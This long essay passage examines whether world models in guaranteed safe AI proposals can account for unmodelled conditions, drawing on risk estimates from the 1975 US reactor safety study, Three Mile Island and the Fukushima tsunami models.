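# Can a world model's stated uncertainty cover conditions nobody modelled?

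## How a world model states its own uncertainty, and three ways it can leave something out

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Most current safety work relies on testing, in which researchers give a system difficult inputs, look for harmful behaviour and correct what they find. Under these proposals, developers would also write a mathematical description of the system's environment and define harm within that description. They would then prove that the system avoids harm, or calculate the chance that it doesn't. The approach borrows from aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask for calculated risks as well as test results. Advocates hope to use it in places such as power grids and water systems, where one serious failure can kill people.

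A proof of this kind is only as good as the description behind it. Advocates accept this, but say the description should include a statement of its own possible error, given as probabilities or ranges of probabilities. Engineers have long faced the question of whether such a statement can cover conditions nobody thought to describe. Reactor designers and grid planners have published risk figures and worst cases for decades, and some turned out badly wrong.

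### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave several older research agendas a shared name and structure. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change the world. A *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI system meets the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit.

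A verifier needs a world model because most harms happen outside the computer. Without one, it can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it can check that a grid controller never orders two circuit breakers open at the same moment. To check that customers keep their power, it needs some account of what happens to the grid when a breaker opens. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for as much detail as the specification and the setting require, so the account need not be complete.

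The result is a *safety guarantee*, a proof or bound showing that the system meets its requirement relative to the world model. Every such guarantee, however strong, is relative to the model because the model supplies the proof's premises. This includes a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, which is near the top of the paper's scale of verifiers. It also includes the extreme case, a proof that the probability of failure is zero.

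*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes software that learns the rules of puzzle-like games by playing them, writes the rules in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof), and proves which positions a player can or cannot reach. Some of the proofs concern sequences of moves that nobody has tried. Lean checks that the proofs follow from the learned rules, but only further play can show whether those rules fit the game. This is acceptable in a puzzle with immediate feedback, where a wrong rule leads to one move with an unexpected result, but on a power grid that unexpected result may be an accident.

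The main definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. An *unknown unknown*, meaning a condition that matters to safety and that the modellers did not consider, breaks this requirement. By this definition, a system operating among unknown unknowns was never a guaranteed safe system, but its certificate would not show this, because the verifier has only the model to work from.

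Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They first reply that a model can and should include uncertainty about itself. The verifier takes this uncertainty into account, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. They also give a short formula for a model with a known chance of error. Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. That seems to prove less than they need, because a model good enough for one plan can omit everything the plan does not involve. Finally, they note that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that a regulator or the public can challenge them.

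The last reply works well for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but less well for assumptions that nobody noticed making. An engineer who multiplies two failure probabilities has assumed that the failures are independent, even if the word "independent" appears nowhere in the document.

### The formal definition

Appendix B of the paper puts the scheme into mathematics. It starts from a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations. The AI system appears as a policy, a rule that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model, m, is a function of this form:

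m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The right-hand side is easiest to read from the inside out. O × S is the collection of all pairs of one observation and one next state. Δ(O × S) is the collection of all probability distributions over those pairs, or every way of dividing a total probability of 1 among them. P stands for the subsets of that collection. So the model takes the present state and an action and returns one of these subsets, a set of probability distributions over what the AI system will observe next and what state the world will move to. If the set has a single member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. A larger set expresses doubt about which distribution is right.

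The specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of harm that the model allows. The verifier computes that value or estimates a range for it. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible region, for example below one in a million.

The modellers have to choose S and O before they can write m, and nothing later in the construction changes them. Together the two sets make up the *outcome space*, the full list of states and events that the model can describe. Take a model of a railway crossing whose states record where the train is and whether the barrier is up or down. The model could return a thousand distributions that differ on how often the barrier sticks, but each would divide its probability among positions of the train and the barrier. None would give any probability to a car stalled on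 the track, because no state in S contains a car.

Adding distributions does not add the missing car. The modellers could include every possible distribution over trains and barriers, which would allow any event in the outcome space to have any probability from 0 to 1. The model would then express complete ignorance about trains and barriers, but it would still leave out the car. The specification has the same gap. It can forbid "train present, barrier up", but it cannot forbid a collision with a car because the model has no cars.

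Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would bring. At the top of the ranking, engineers use no particular model and instead prove that the specification holds in every possible world. In the terms of Appendix B, "every world model" means every function of the form above for the chosen A, S and O. Such a proof would survive any error about probabilities or about how one state leads to another, but it would still cover only trains and barriers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that degree of rigour for components such as sensors and rule it out for social phenomena.

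The function m takes only the present state and the action as input, so the past matters only as far as S records it. If the barrier's motor wears out with use and the states in S don't record wear, the model cannot represent an old motor as less reliable than a new one. It can still include distributions in which the motor is unreliable at every age, which may be enough for safety but would cause some false alarms.

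### Two generators and a frost

An invented example shows what a set of distributions adds to a single one. A hospital has two backup generators, and each has a 0.01 probability of not starting when the mains supply fails. The outcome space has four members: both start, only the first fails, only the second fails, both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation when they describe fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to combine component failures. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n².

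Now suppose the figure of 0.01 comes from a short test in mild weather, and the hospital's engineers can justify only a range of 0.005 to 0.02. They have no evidence for choosing one value in that range over another. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify a single probability. Researchers often contrast it with Bayesian uncertainty, which they express as a single distribution and revise with new evidence.

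Modellers usually represent Knightian uncertainty mathematically with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions used together because the evidence does not single one out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the idea to Levi in 1980 and Walley in 1991. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) defines it as a set in which every member is a plausible account of the phenomenon and none is privileged. Modellers then use the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives to an event. The highest, called the event's *upper probability*, is usually the one that matters for safety.

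For the hospital, the upper probability of losing both generators is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the lower probability is 0.000025. Both papers require a credal set to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Averaging independent distributions can produce slightly dependent ones. For example, in an equal mixture of "both generators are good" and "both are poor", the two failures occur together slightly more often than they would if they were independent. The upper probability stays at 0.0004, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged.

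A frost thickens the fuel in both tanks on the same night, which accounts for 0.008 of each generator's 0.01 probability of failure. The engineers had the figure for each generator exactly right, but the probability of losing both is about 0.008 because the frost disables them together. The remaining 0.002 for each generator adds only about four in a million. The probability of losing both is therefore eighty times the original estimate and twenty times the upper bound that was supposed to allow for error. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*.

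We can get a bound that holds however the failures are related by not assuming they are independent. Two generators cannot both fail more often than either one fails, so if each fails with probability at most 0.02, both fail with probability at most 0.02. This bound covers failures caused by frost, even though nobody mentioned frost.

| What the model assumes | Upper probability that both fail | Covers the true figure of 0.008? |
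|---|---|---|
| 0.01 each, independent | 0.0001 | No |
| 0.005 to 0.02 each, independent | 0.0004 | No |
| 0.01 each, any dependence | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.005 to 0.02 each, any dependence | 0.02 | Yes |

The third row shows that dropping the independence assumption is enough on its own, even with the original 0.01 unchanged. The engineers had stated their uncertainty honestly in the width of the intervals, but the error came from multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent.

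The wider bound makes redundant systems harder to certify. Suppose the hospital requires the chance of losing both generators to stay below 0.001. If the verifier assumes independence, it calculates a chance of 0.0004 and certifies the system, even though the true risk is eight times the limit. Without that assumption, it calculates an upper bound of 0.02 and cannot certify the system. Buying a third or fourth generator of the same kind would not help, because no number of machines can lower the bound without a claim about how their failures are related. Redundancy is worth paying for only under some assumption of that kind, so engineers have a continuing reason to assume independence again.

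### Missing variables, fixed assumptions, underweighted possibilities

The frost was a *fixed assumption*: the model could describe the condition, but every version of the model ruled it out. The list of outcomes included "both fail", and the engineers could have included a distribution that gave it a probability of 0.008. Their credal set left that distribution out because they had built every member from independent failures. This kind of omission can be hard to notice in a large and apparently cautious set of distributions, since the members may differ in every respect except the one that matters.

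A *missing variable* is a more basic omission, because the model cannot describe the condition at all. If both generators start but deliver a voltage high enough to burn out the ventilators they power, the four-outcome model classifies the night as "both start", which the specification counts as safe. Dropping the independence assumption or adjusting the probabilities in any other way doesn't fix this. Somebody has to change the outcome space, either by adding voltage or by redefining success as working ventilators.

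An *underweighted possibility* is a condition that the model includes but gives far too little probability. Suppose the engineers had thought of frost and put its chance of stopping both machines at 0.0002, with independent faults making up the rest of each machine's 0.01 chance of stopping. The probability of both stopping would then be about 0.0003, again far below 0.008. An ordinary interval would have covered this error if the engineers had made it wide enough and put it around the right number.

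The same cold night can fall under any of the three, because the label describes a particular model and depends on what the engineers wrote down. The label matters because the repairs differ. A missing variable needs a new outcome space, a fixed assumption needs a larger set of distributions, and an underweighted possibility needs a better or wider estimate. After an accident, someone can nearly always say that a model could have described what happened if it had one more parameter. The fair test therefore takes the model as it stood when people were relying on it, with the inputs and outcomes it had then. By that test, each infrastructure failure below gets one of these labels, or more than one where an organisation used several models.

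### What proponents promise for infrastructure

David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper, makes the boldest claim for infrastructure in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), written for a general audience a few weeks after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Dalrymple writes that grid operators keep wide safety margins partly because they have no detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. The margins are expensive: Britain's operator spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. AI systems could run the grid closer to its real limits and detect trouble sooner. But testing covers only a tiny fraction of the situations such a system would meet, so Dalrymple asks for mathematical guarantees that hold under all conditions, "including edge cases we haven't explicitly anticipated".

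In the method set out above, experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or a reserve of backup power into equations. The AI system has to prove that its actions will keep every safety variable within bounds, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone deploys the system. The article later limits the guarantee to "a context that is consistent with the mathematical model", and operators would monitor the running system to check that the context stays consistent.

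Whether the promise and the limit are compatible depends on what counts as an unanticipated edge case. The article's main example is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave while cloud cuts the output of renewable plants. Nobody had tested that combination, but temperature, transformer load and renewable output are all ordinary variables in a grid model, so a proof that holds for all their values covers the combination even if nobody thought of it. This advantage over testing also lets *Algebraic World Model* prove things about untried moves.

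The article's second example, in which several substations fail at once during a cyberattack, is harder to classify. A model covers this if it allows substations to fail together in any pattern. If it instead treats their failures as independent, it has a fixed assumption of the same sort as the hospital's, and the proof still holds. The guarantee cannot extend to a condition outside the outcome space, and on a strict reading of the limit it does not. But the article never distinguishes new combinations of known variables from new variables, so a reader could easily believe that the guarantee covers both.

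Dalrymple was more guarded about this in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an earlier document for researchers. It is the original thesis of a £59 million programme of the same name, which Dalrymple was the first to direct. The programme is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. The thesis lists what makes a field suitable for an early demonstration. The field should be "known in principle", which excludes fields where scientists lack a solid shared understanding or where the phenomenon is hard to measure. The difficulty should come from the number of components, and electricity grids are among the examples. Using this criterion means assuming that missing variables are rare in such fields. The engineers who wrote the models behind past infrastructure failures had mostly made the same assumption.

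The thesis also calls for a modelling language in which people from any field can write world models, with probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty in one framework. The language deliberately leaves open which kinds of thing exist in the world, but each model written in it still has its own list of states. Human auditors have to approve that list, and the thesis treats their approval as the root of trust for everything the verifier proves.

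### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the proofs and let another AI system act only within agreed limits, and to demonstrate it on an economically important task such as balancing a grid. In November 2025 the programme changed course because frontier models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports the conclusion that many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would soon arrive without it. ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand and focused on the modelling and proof tools. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although projects already under way continued. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another author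 of the 2024 paper, took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into the tools and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. Energy and other physical systems come later, as the tools mature, and the programme ends in late 2027. The programme still aims to support both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann places "imprecise probabilistic" models, the class that includes credal sets, among the programme's more ambitious targets for verification. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will increasingly have to rely on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help human auditors find hidden assumptions.

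ARIA's *Funded projects* records that some of the theory teams ARIA hired to represent different sources of uncertainty were still working in September 2026, while others had finished. By December, the open call on the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Software suits the method because engineers write most of a program's surroundings themselves. They cannot do that for a grid or a dam, and the evidence on how reliable stated uncertainty is for those systems comes from models that engineers built long before the programme began.

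## The 1975 US reactor safety study and the error bands its reviewers rejected

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. It had no way to calculate how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, and it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

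In 1972 the agency replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the agency's regulatory work in January 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400. The NRC now describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of calculation that advocates of guaranteed safe AI have in mind when they cite nuclear power as a model.

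### From component failures to a core-melt frequency

Rasmussen's team studied two plants closely, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel in the reactor core to melt, so the main task was to estimate how often it would melt.

The team began with event trees, which start from something going wrong and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. In their simplified example, a large cooling pipe breaks. What happens next depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Two possibilities at each of four points give 16 sequences. The team then removed the impossible ones. For instance, if the power fails, none of the other systems can run,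 so that path has no further branches.

Each branch needs a probability, but few safety systems had failed often enough for the team to estimate one from past failures. The team therefore drew fault trees, which start from the failure of a whole system and work back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, maintenance mistakes and operator errors that could cause it. Records existed for many of these smaller failures, though some came from outside the nuclear industry.

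The team knew the failure rates were uncertain, so they gave each one a probability distribution, usually a log-normal, which looks like a bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten. A computer drew one value from each distribution, combined them into a result, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results became the error band.

The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. With 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The summary gave an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction for its accident probabilities, so the range for core melt was one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

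### A broken pipe and a failed pump

In one of the study's shortest accident sequences, a large pipe breaks and the emergency system that should inject cooling water fails. The team estimated that this would happen about twice in a million reactor-years, with an error band of roughly a factor of ten.

The figures for the two steps below are illustrative, but they multiply to the study's result. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of 10, and that injection then fails one time in 50, give or take a factor of 3. The central estimate is 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002. The two error factors do not simply multiply to 30, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. For log-normal distributions, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

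ln F = √((ln 10)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 2.55, so F ≈ 13

The band therefore runs from about 0.16 to 26 in a million. The pipe break contributes about four-fifths of the sum under the square root, so better data on pumps would hardly narrow the band. Rasmussen's team also found that the pipe break dominated the uncertainty in this sequence.

The error band for a total can be narrower than the bands for its parts. If ten equally likely sequences each have an error factor of 10 and their errors are independent, high and low values partly cancel, and the factor for the sum falls to roughly 3. The factor stays at 10 if all ten sequences depend on the same doubtful failure rate, because their errors then don't cancel. A narrow band on the total therefore depends partly on the assumption that the errors are unrelated.

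The team looked for links between failures. In the pipe-break sequence, they allowed for the chance that a fragment from a coolant pump's flywheel could disable part of the injection system. But they could only allow for links that somebody had noticed. They called this the most uncertain area of the study.

The same limit applies to whole accident sequences. Suppose cores also melt once in 2,000 reactor-years by a route nobody modelled. The true total is then about one in 1,800, well outside the published range. The missing route adds zero to the total in every random draw, so more draws or better pipe data cannot reveal the error. Someone could widen the final band by hand to allow for it, since "the core melts" is already one of the model's outcomes, but the width would then come from judgement about what was missing and not from the component data.

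In the summary, the team conceded that they could not prove they had included every important sequence. They thought a serious omission was unlikely because they knew where a plant's radioactivity was and which physical processes could melt fuel, and had used that knowledge to screen thousands of possible paths.

### The Lewis review

Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected to the study, especially its summary, which compared the risk of reactor accidents with that of meteorites. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the general method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the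 error bounds were "greatly understated". They judged a factor of five too small but declined to offer a replacement.

Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables every rod, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used the square root of their product, 10⁻⁹, as the estimate. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the team's estimate. The team assumed independence, which had misled the hospital's engineers in the earlier example,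 only for the lower bound, but this still made the estimate a thousand times lower than the upper bound.

The effect on the final answer may have been smaller than this suggests. NRC staff made another estimate for the whole shutdown system, using a test in which the system on a US-designed reactor in Germany had not worked, and their figure was only four or five times the study's. The reviewers also found mistakes in the other direction. The study team had given little credit to operators who improvise, as those at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a serious fire in 1975. The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against each other, so they could criticise the width of the error band more confidently than its centre. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had understated its uncertainty.

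The group disagreed about how complete the study was. All accepted that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, so they asked whether a missing accident sequence could at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one since 1975. Some members argued that unlisted sequences would add at most a small multiple to the total, because several hundred reactor-years of operation should have begun to produce warning signs of anything larger. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience. That limit was loose, because a few hundred reactor-years without a melt cannot distinguish a risk of one in 2,000 per reactor-year from one in 20,000.

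In effect, the more confident members were putting a rough upper limit on everything the trees had left out. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave such "other scenarios" a formal category. The limit rested on the absence of warning signs, which is good evidence only if people would have recognised them. In 1982 the NRC released a study of the records for 1969 to 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the researchers screened 19,400 incident reports and identified 169 possible precursors of severe core damage, 52 of them significant. Many of these precursors may have followed paths already on Rasmussen's trees, so the count does not refute the reviewers, but it does show how much searching it took to find the signs.

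The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to rank accident sequences or compare designs, provided that the comparison did not depend on poor data. Anyone quoting the overall results had to mention that the uncertainty was wide and that estimates far below the values set by experience were hard to trust.

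### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut the flow because a gauge reading led them to think the system was too full. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

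Rasmussen's team had analysed the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident. They had studied shutdowns in which a plant loses its normal means of removing heat, and had drawn separate event trees for small leaks. In one of their pipe-break sequences, the probability of losing cooling depended largely on whether operators would set the valves correctly. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the study ranked such shutdowns, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

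This is the defenders' best argument. Regulators who had followed the ranking would have spent more effort on the kind of accident that happened and less on the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety debates. The modest release also fits the study's prediction that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant.

The detail is less favourable to the study, because the team's trees assumed that each system either worked or failed, and that each core either melted completely or did not melt. Counting partial failures and partial melts as complete ones was cautious, but it left no way to describe what the operators did at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps there worked, but the operators turned them down because of a misleading reading that the leak itself had helped to produce. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of a small leak by an ordinary failure rate for the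 pumps misses that connection, even if the rate includes valves that operators forget to open.

The plant was also a different make from Surry, and its steam generators held less water, which gave operators less time. The reviewers had already criticised the team for extending results from two reactors to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences.

The earlier label *underweighted possibility* fits best. The outcome space included a small leak followed by a loss of cooling water, and the error was mostly in the probability assigned to it. Treating the leak and the operators' decision as separate failures would be a fixed assumption within that sequence, and a likely reason for a low estimate.

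It is harder to say how low the total was. The reviewers had counted some 300 reactor-years for the largest US commercial reactors by 1978. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time is about 1.5 per cent. At the top of the stated range, one in 4,000, it is about 7 per cent. The accident was therefore unlikely on the study's own figures, but a single event is not enough to show that the band was wrong.

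### Counting accidents

Power reactors around the world have now operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, a period in which Rasmussen's figure implies about one core melt. Accidents have destroyed the cores of five large reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors worldwide | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
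| Accidents worldwide | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents in the US | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

All three rates are several times higher than the 1975 estimate, and the first is at the edge of the estimate's stated range. They are also higher than the rates commonly reported in later studies of individual US plants, which ran from about one in 10,000 to one in a million.

Whether this gap counts against the calculations depends partly on how one counts accidents. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately treats them as independent evidence, although one tsunami disabled them all. Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike anything Rasmussen's team had studied, and leaving it out lowers the world rate. Including partial fuel melts at older, smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, raises it. There are also so few accidents that chance could explain the gap.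 If the true average were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, a period of that length would still have three or more about 8 per cent of the time.

Another dispute is over what the estimates describe. The historical rate covers all the reactors that have operated, including old ones, while a modern estimate describes one plant as it is now, after the changes that owners made to equipment and training following each accident. Rasmussen's team warned readers in advance not to multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors that some expected by 2000, because they thought newer plants would be safer. The argument is reasonable, but anyone could use it to defend any estimate against the past record, since repairs after each accident lower the next calculated risk. Only future operation can test the new figure, and at one melt in 100,000 reactor-years, the world's present fleet of some 400 reactors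 would average one melt about every 250 years.

Early defenders were much more confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the core-melt figure with the operating record, in one version including the US Navy's reactors, and concluded that the figure could not be an underestimate. The worldwide count has made that conclusion hard to maintain, at least for reactors in general, though the count is close to the pessimistic end of the range that Science Applications, Inc. allowed. The defenders disagreed about the width of the error band. Science Applications, Inc. judged the study's error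 bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the Lewis group, but the 1981 paper cites an Electric Power Research Institute report that found the bounds perhaps understated, though not necessarily by much.

### Completeness uncertainty

US regulators now call what the band left out *completeness uncertainty*, which concerns contributors to risk that are not in the model. Drouin, Parry and colleagues (2009), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, which the NRC revised in 2017, distinguish it from two more familiar kinds. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the value of a number, such as a pump's failure rate, and analysts carry it through the calculation much as Rasmussen's team did. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump seal behaves when it loses cooling. Analysts usually test it by changing the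 assumption and seeing whether the decision changes.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. A plant's risk study may leave out fires or cover only periods when the reactor is at full power. Analysts can extend the model, or use a simple pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part is too small to affect the decision. If they can do neither, the plant's owner can limit the proposed change so that it does not depend on the missing part.

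None of these methods works for unknown unknowns, because there is nothing to calculate. For these, the guidance relies on protections outside the risk model. Engineers keep safety margins, so that equipment can withstand more than the calculated load. They also use defence in depth, which means several barriers that do not all depend on the same equipment, and they monitor performance after a change. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment building was sized for a large pipe break, and it held back most of the radioactivity from an accident that began with a stuck valve.

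## Fukushima, 2011, and the tsunami models weighted by experts

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured the sea floor off north-east Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the three running reactors shut down as designed. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Within an hour a tsunami had flooded the site, including the basements that held generators and switchgear. Cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

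The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had based its defences on a calculated worst-case wave. Five years before the accident, its engineers also estimated the probability of a higher one. Their method had experts weight rival models of the same coast, so the estimates included uncertainty about the model itself as well as its parameters.

### How a logic tree works

Rasmussen's team could take many failure rates from records of pumps and valves, but tsunami modellers may have records of only two or three large earthquakes on a stretch of coast in 400 years of written history. Annaka, Satake and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*. *Aleatory* uncertainty is the randomness of earthquakes and their effects, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the model. *Epistemic* uncertainty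 comes from incomplete knowledge of how the earthquakes work.

A single model represents the first kind with a *hazard curve*, which gives the annual probability of a wave above each height. For the second kind, modellers draw a *logic tree*. For each open question, they list the possible answers as branches and give them weights that add up to 1. Each path through the tree is a complete model with its own hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path.

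An invented tree can have just one question: how large can earthquakes off this coast be? The plant stands 10 metres above the sea.

| Largest possible earthquake | Weight | Annual chance of a wave above 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 8.0 | 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Magnitude 8.3 | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Magnitude 8.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The weighted mean is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000136, or about 1 in 7,400 per year. To get the uncertainty band, modellers sort the branches from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach the percentage they want. The median here is 1 in 100,000 and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher.

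Suppose a magnitude 9 rupture, which is on none of the branches, happens about once in 500 years and always sends a wave over the site. The true annual chance is then at least 0.002, twice the 95th percentile and almost 15 times the mean. No other choice of weights would have produced a figure that high, because every listed branch gives a lower one. The band measures how far the listed models disagree, and a rupture that they all leave out has a weight of zero, however wide the band is.

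Adding the rupture as a fourth branch helps only partly. If the experts give it a weight of 0.04 and shrink the other weights in proportion, the mean rises by about half, to 0.00021. The 95th percentile does not change, because the first three branches still hold 96 per cent of the weight. Someone who reads only the band could miss a minority hypothesis that the experts had included.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), whose guidelines the country's nuclear operators followed, describes the real procedure in *確率論的津波ハザード解析の方法* (2011), a manual of probabilistic tsunami analysis that its tsunami committee completed in 2009. The committee explains the 80th percentile as the probability that eight experts in ten would accept as high enough. It warns that one scenario with a very small weight can sharply raise the mean, and recommends calculating both the mean and the 80th percentile.

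### The branches for the Japan Trench

TEPCO's engineers sat on the JSCE committee, whose manual describes in detail a logic tree for this coast. The committee divided the sea floor along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, into zones, and gave each zone a range of magnitudes, an average interval between large earthquakes and a fault model. When the uncertainty came from scarce data, the committee calculated a margin of error and represented it with three branches, usually weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. When specialists disagreed in principle, it preferred to set the weights by sending them a questionnaire. It described the resulting weights as current judgements about which view would prove right, with no direct bearing on scientific truth.

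The disagreement that mattered most for Fukushima concerned *tsunami earthquakes*, which happen on the shallow part of the plate boundary near the trench and raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The committee recognised two off the Sanriku coast to the north, in 1611 and 1896, and one off the Boso peninsula to the south, in 1677. Nobody knew of one off Fukushima, which lies between the two areas. The questionnaire offered three options: such earthquakes might happen only where they had happened before, anywhere along the trench but with less slip in the south, or anywhere along the trench with as much slip as in 1896.

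The third option included a large wave at Fukushima in the logic tree, but two of the committee's choices left out the magnitude 9 rupture that occurred in 2011.

The first concerned size. The largest past earthquake that the committee listed for any zone of the Japan Trench had a magnitude of 8.5. Because future earthquakes might differ from past ones, the committee gave each zone a range of magnitudes 0.3 or 0.5 wide, and identified eight ways to place that range relative to the largest known earthquake. Three of the eight placed the range mostly above that earthquake. The committee said that these three might be worth considering where history recorded only one earthquake, but that the questionnaire could normally omit them. The remaining five allowed magnitudes up to about 8.75. If the other three followed the same steps of 0.1, the highest would have reached about 8.95. The questionnaire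 therefore gave the experts no way to say that the next earthquake might be much bigger than any on record.

The second choice was how far a rupture could extend. The committee allowed neighbouring zones to rupture together only off Miyagi, north of Fukushima, and in a similar pair of zones off Hokkaido. The 2011 rupture ran for roughly 500 kilometres through several zones. The committee had two models of the 869 earthquake, then the largest known on that coast, and the longer rupture in them was 200 kilometres.

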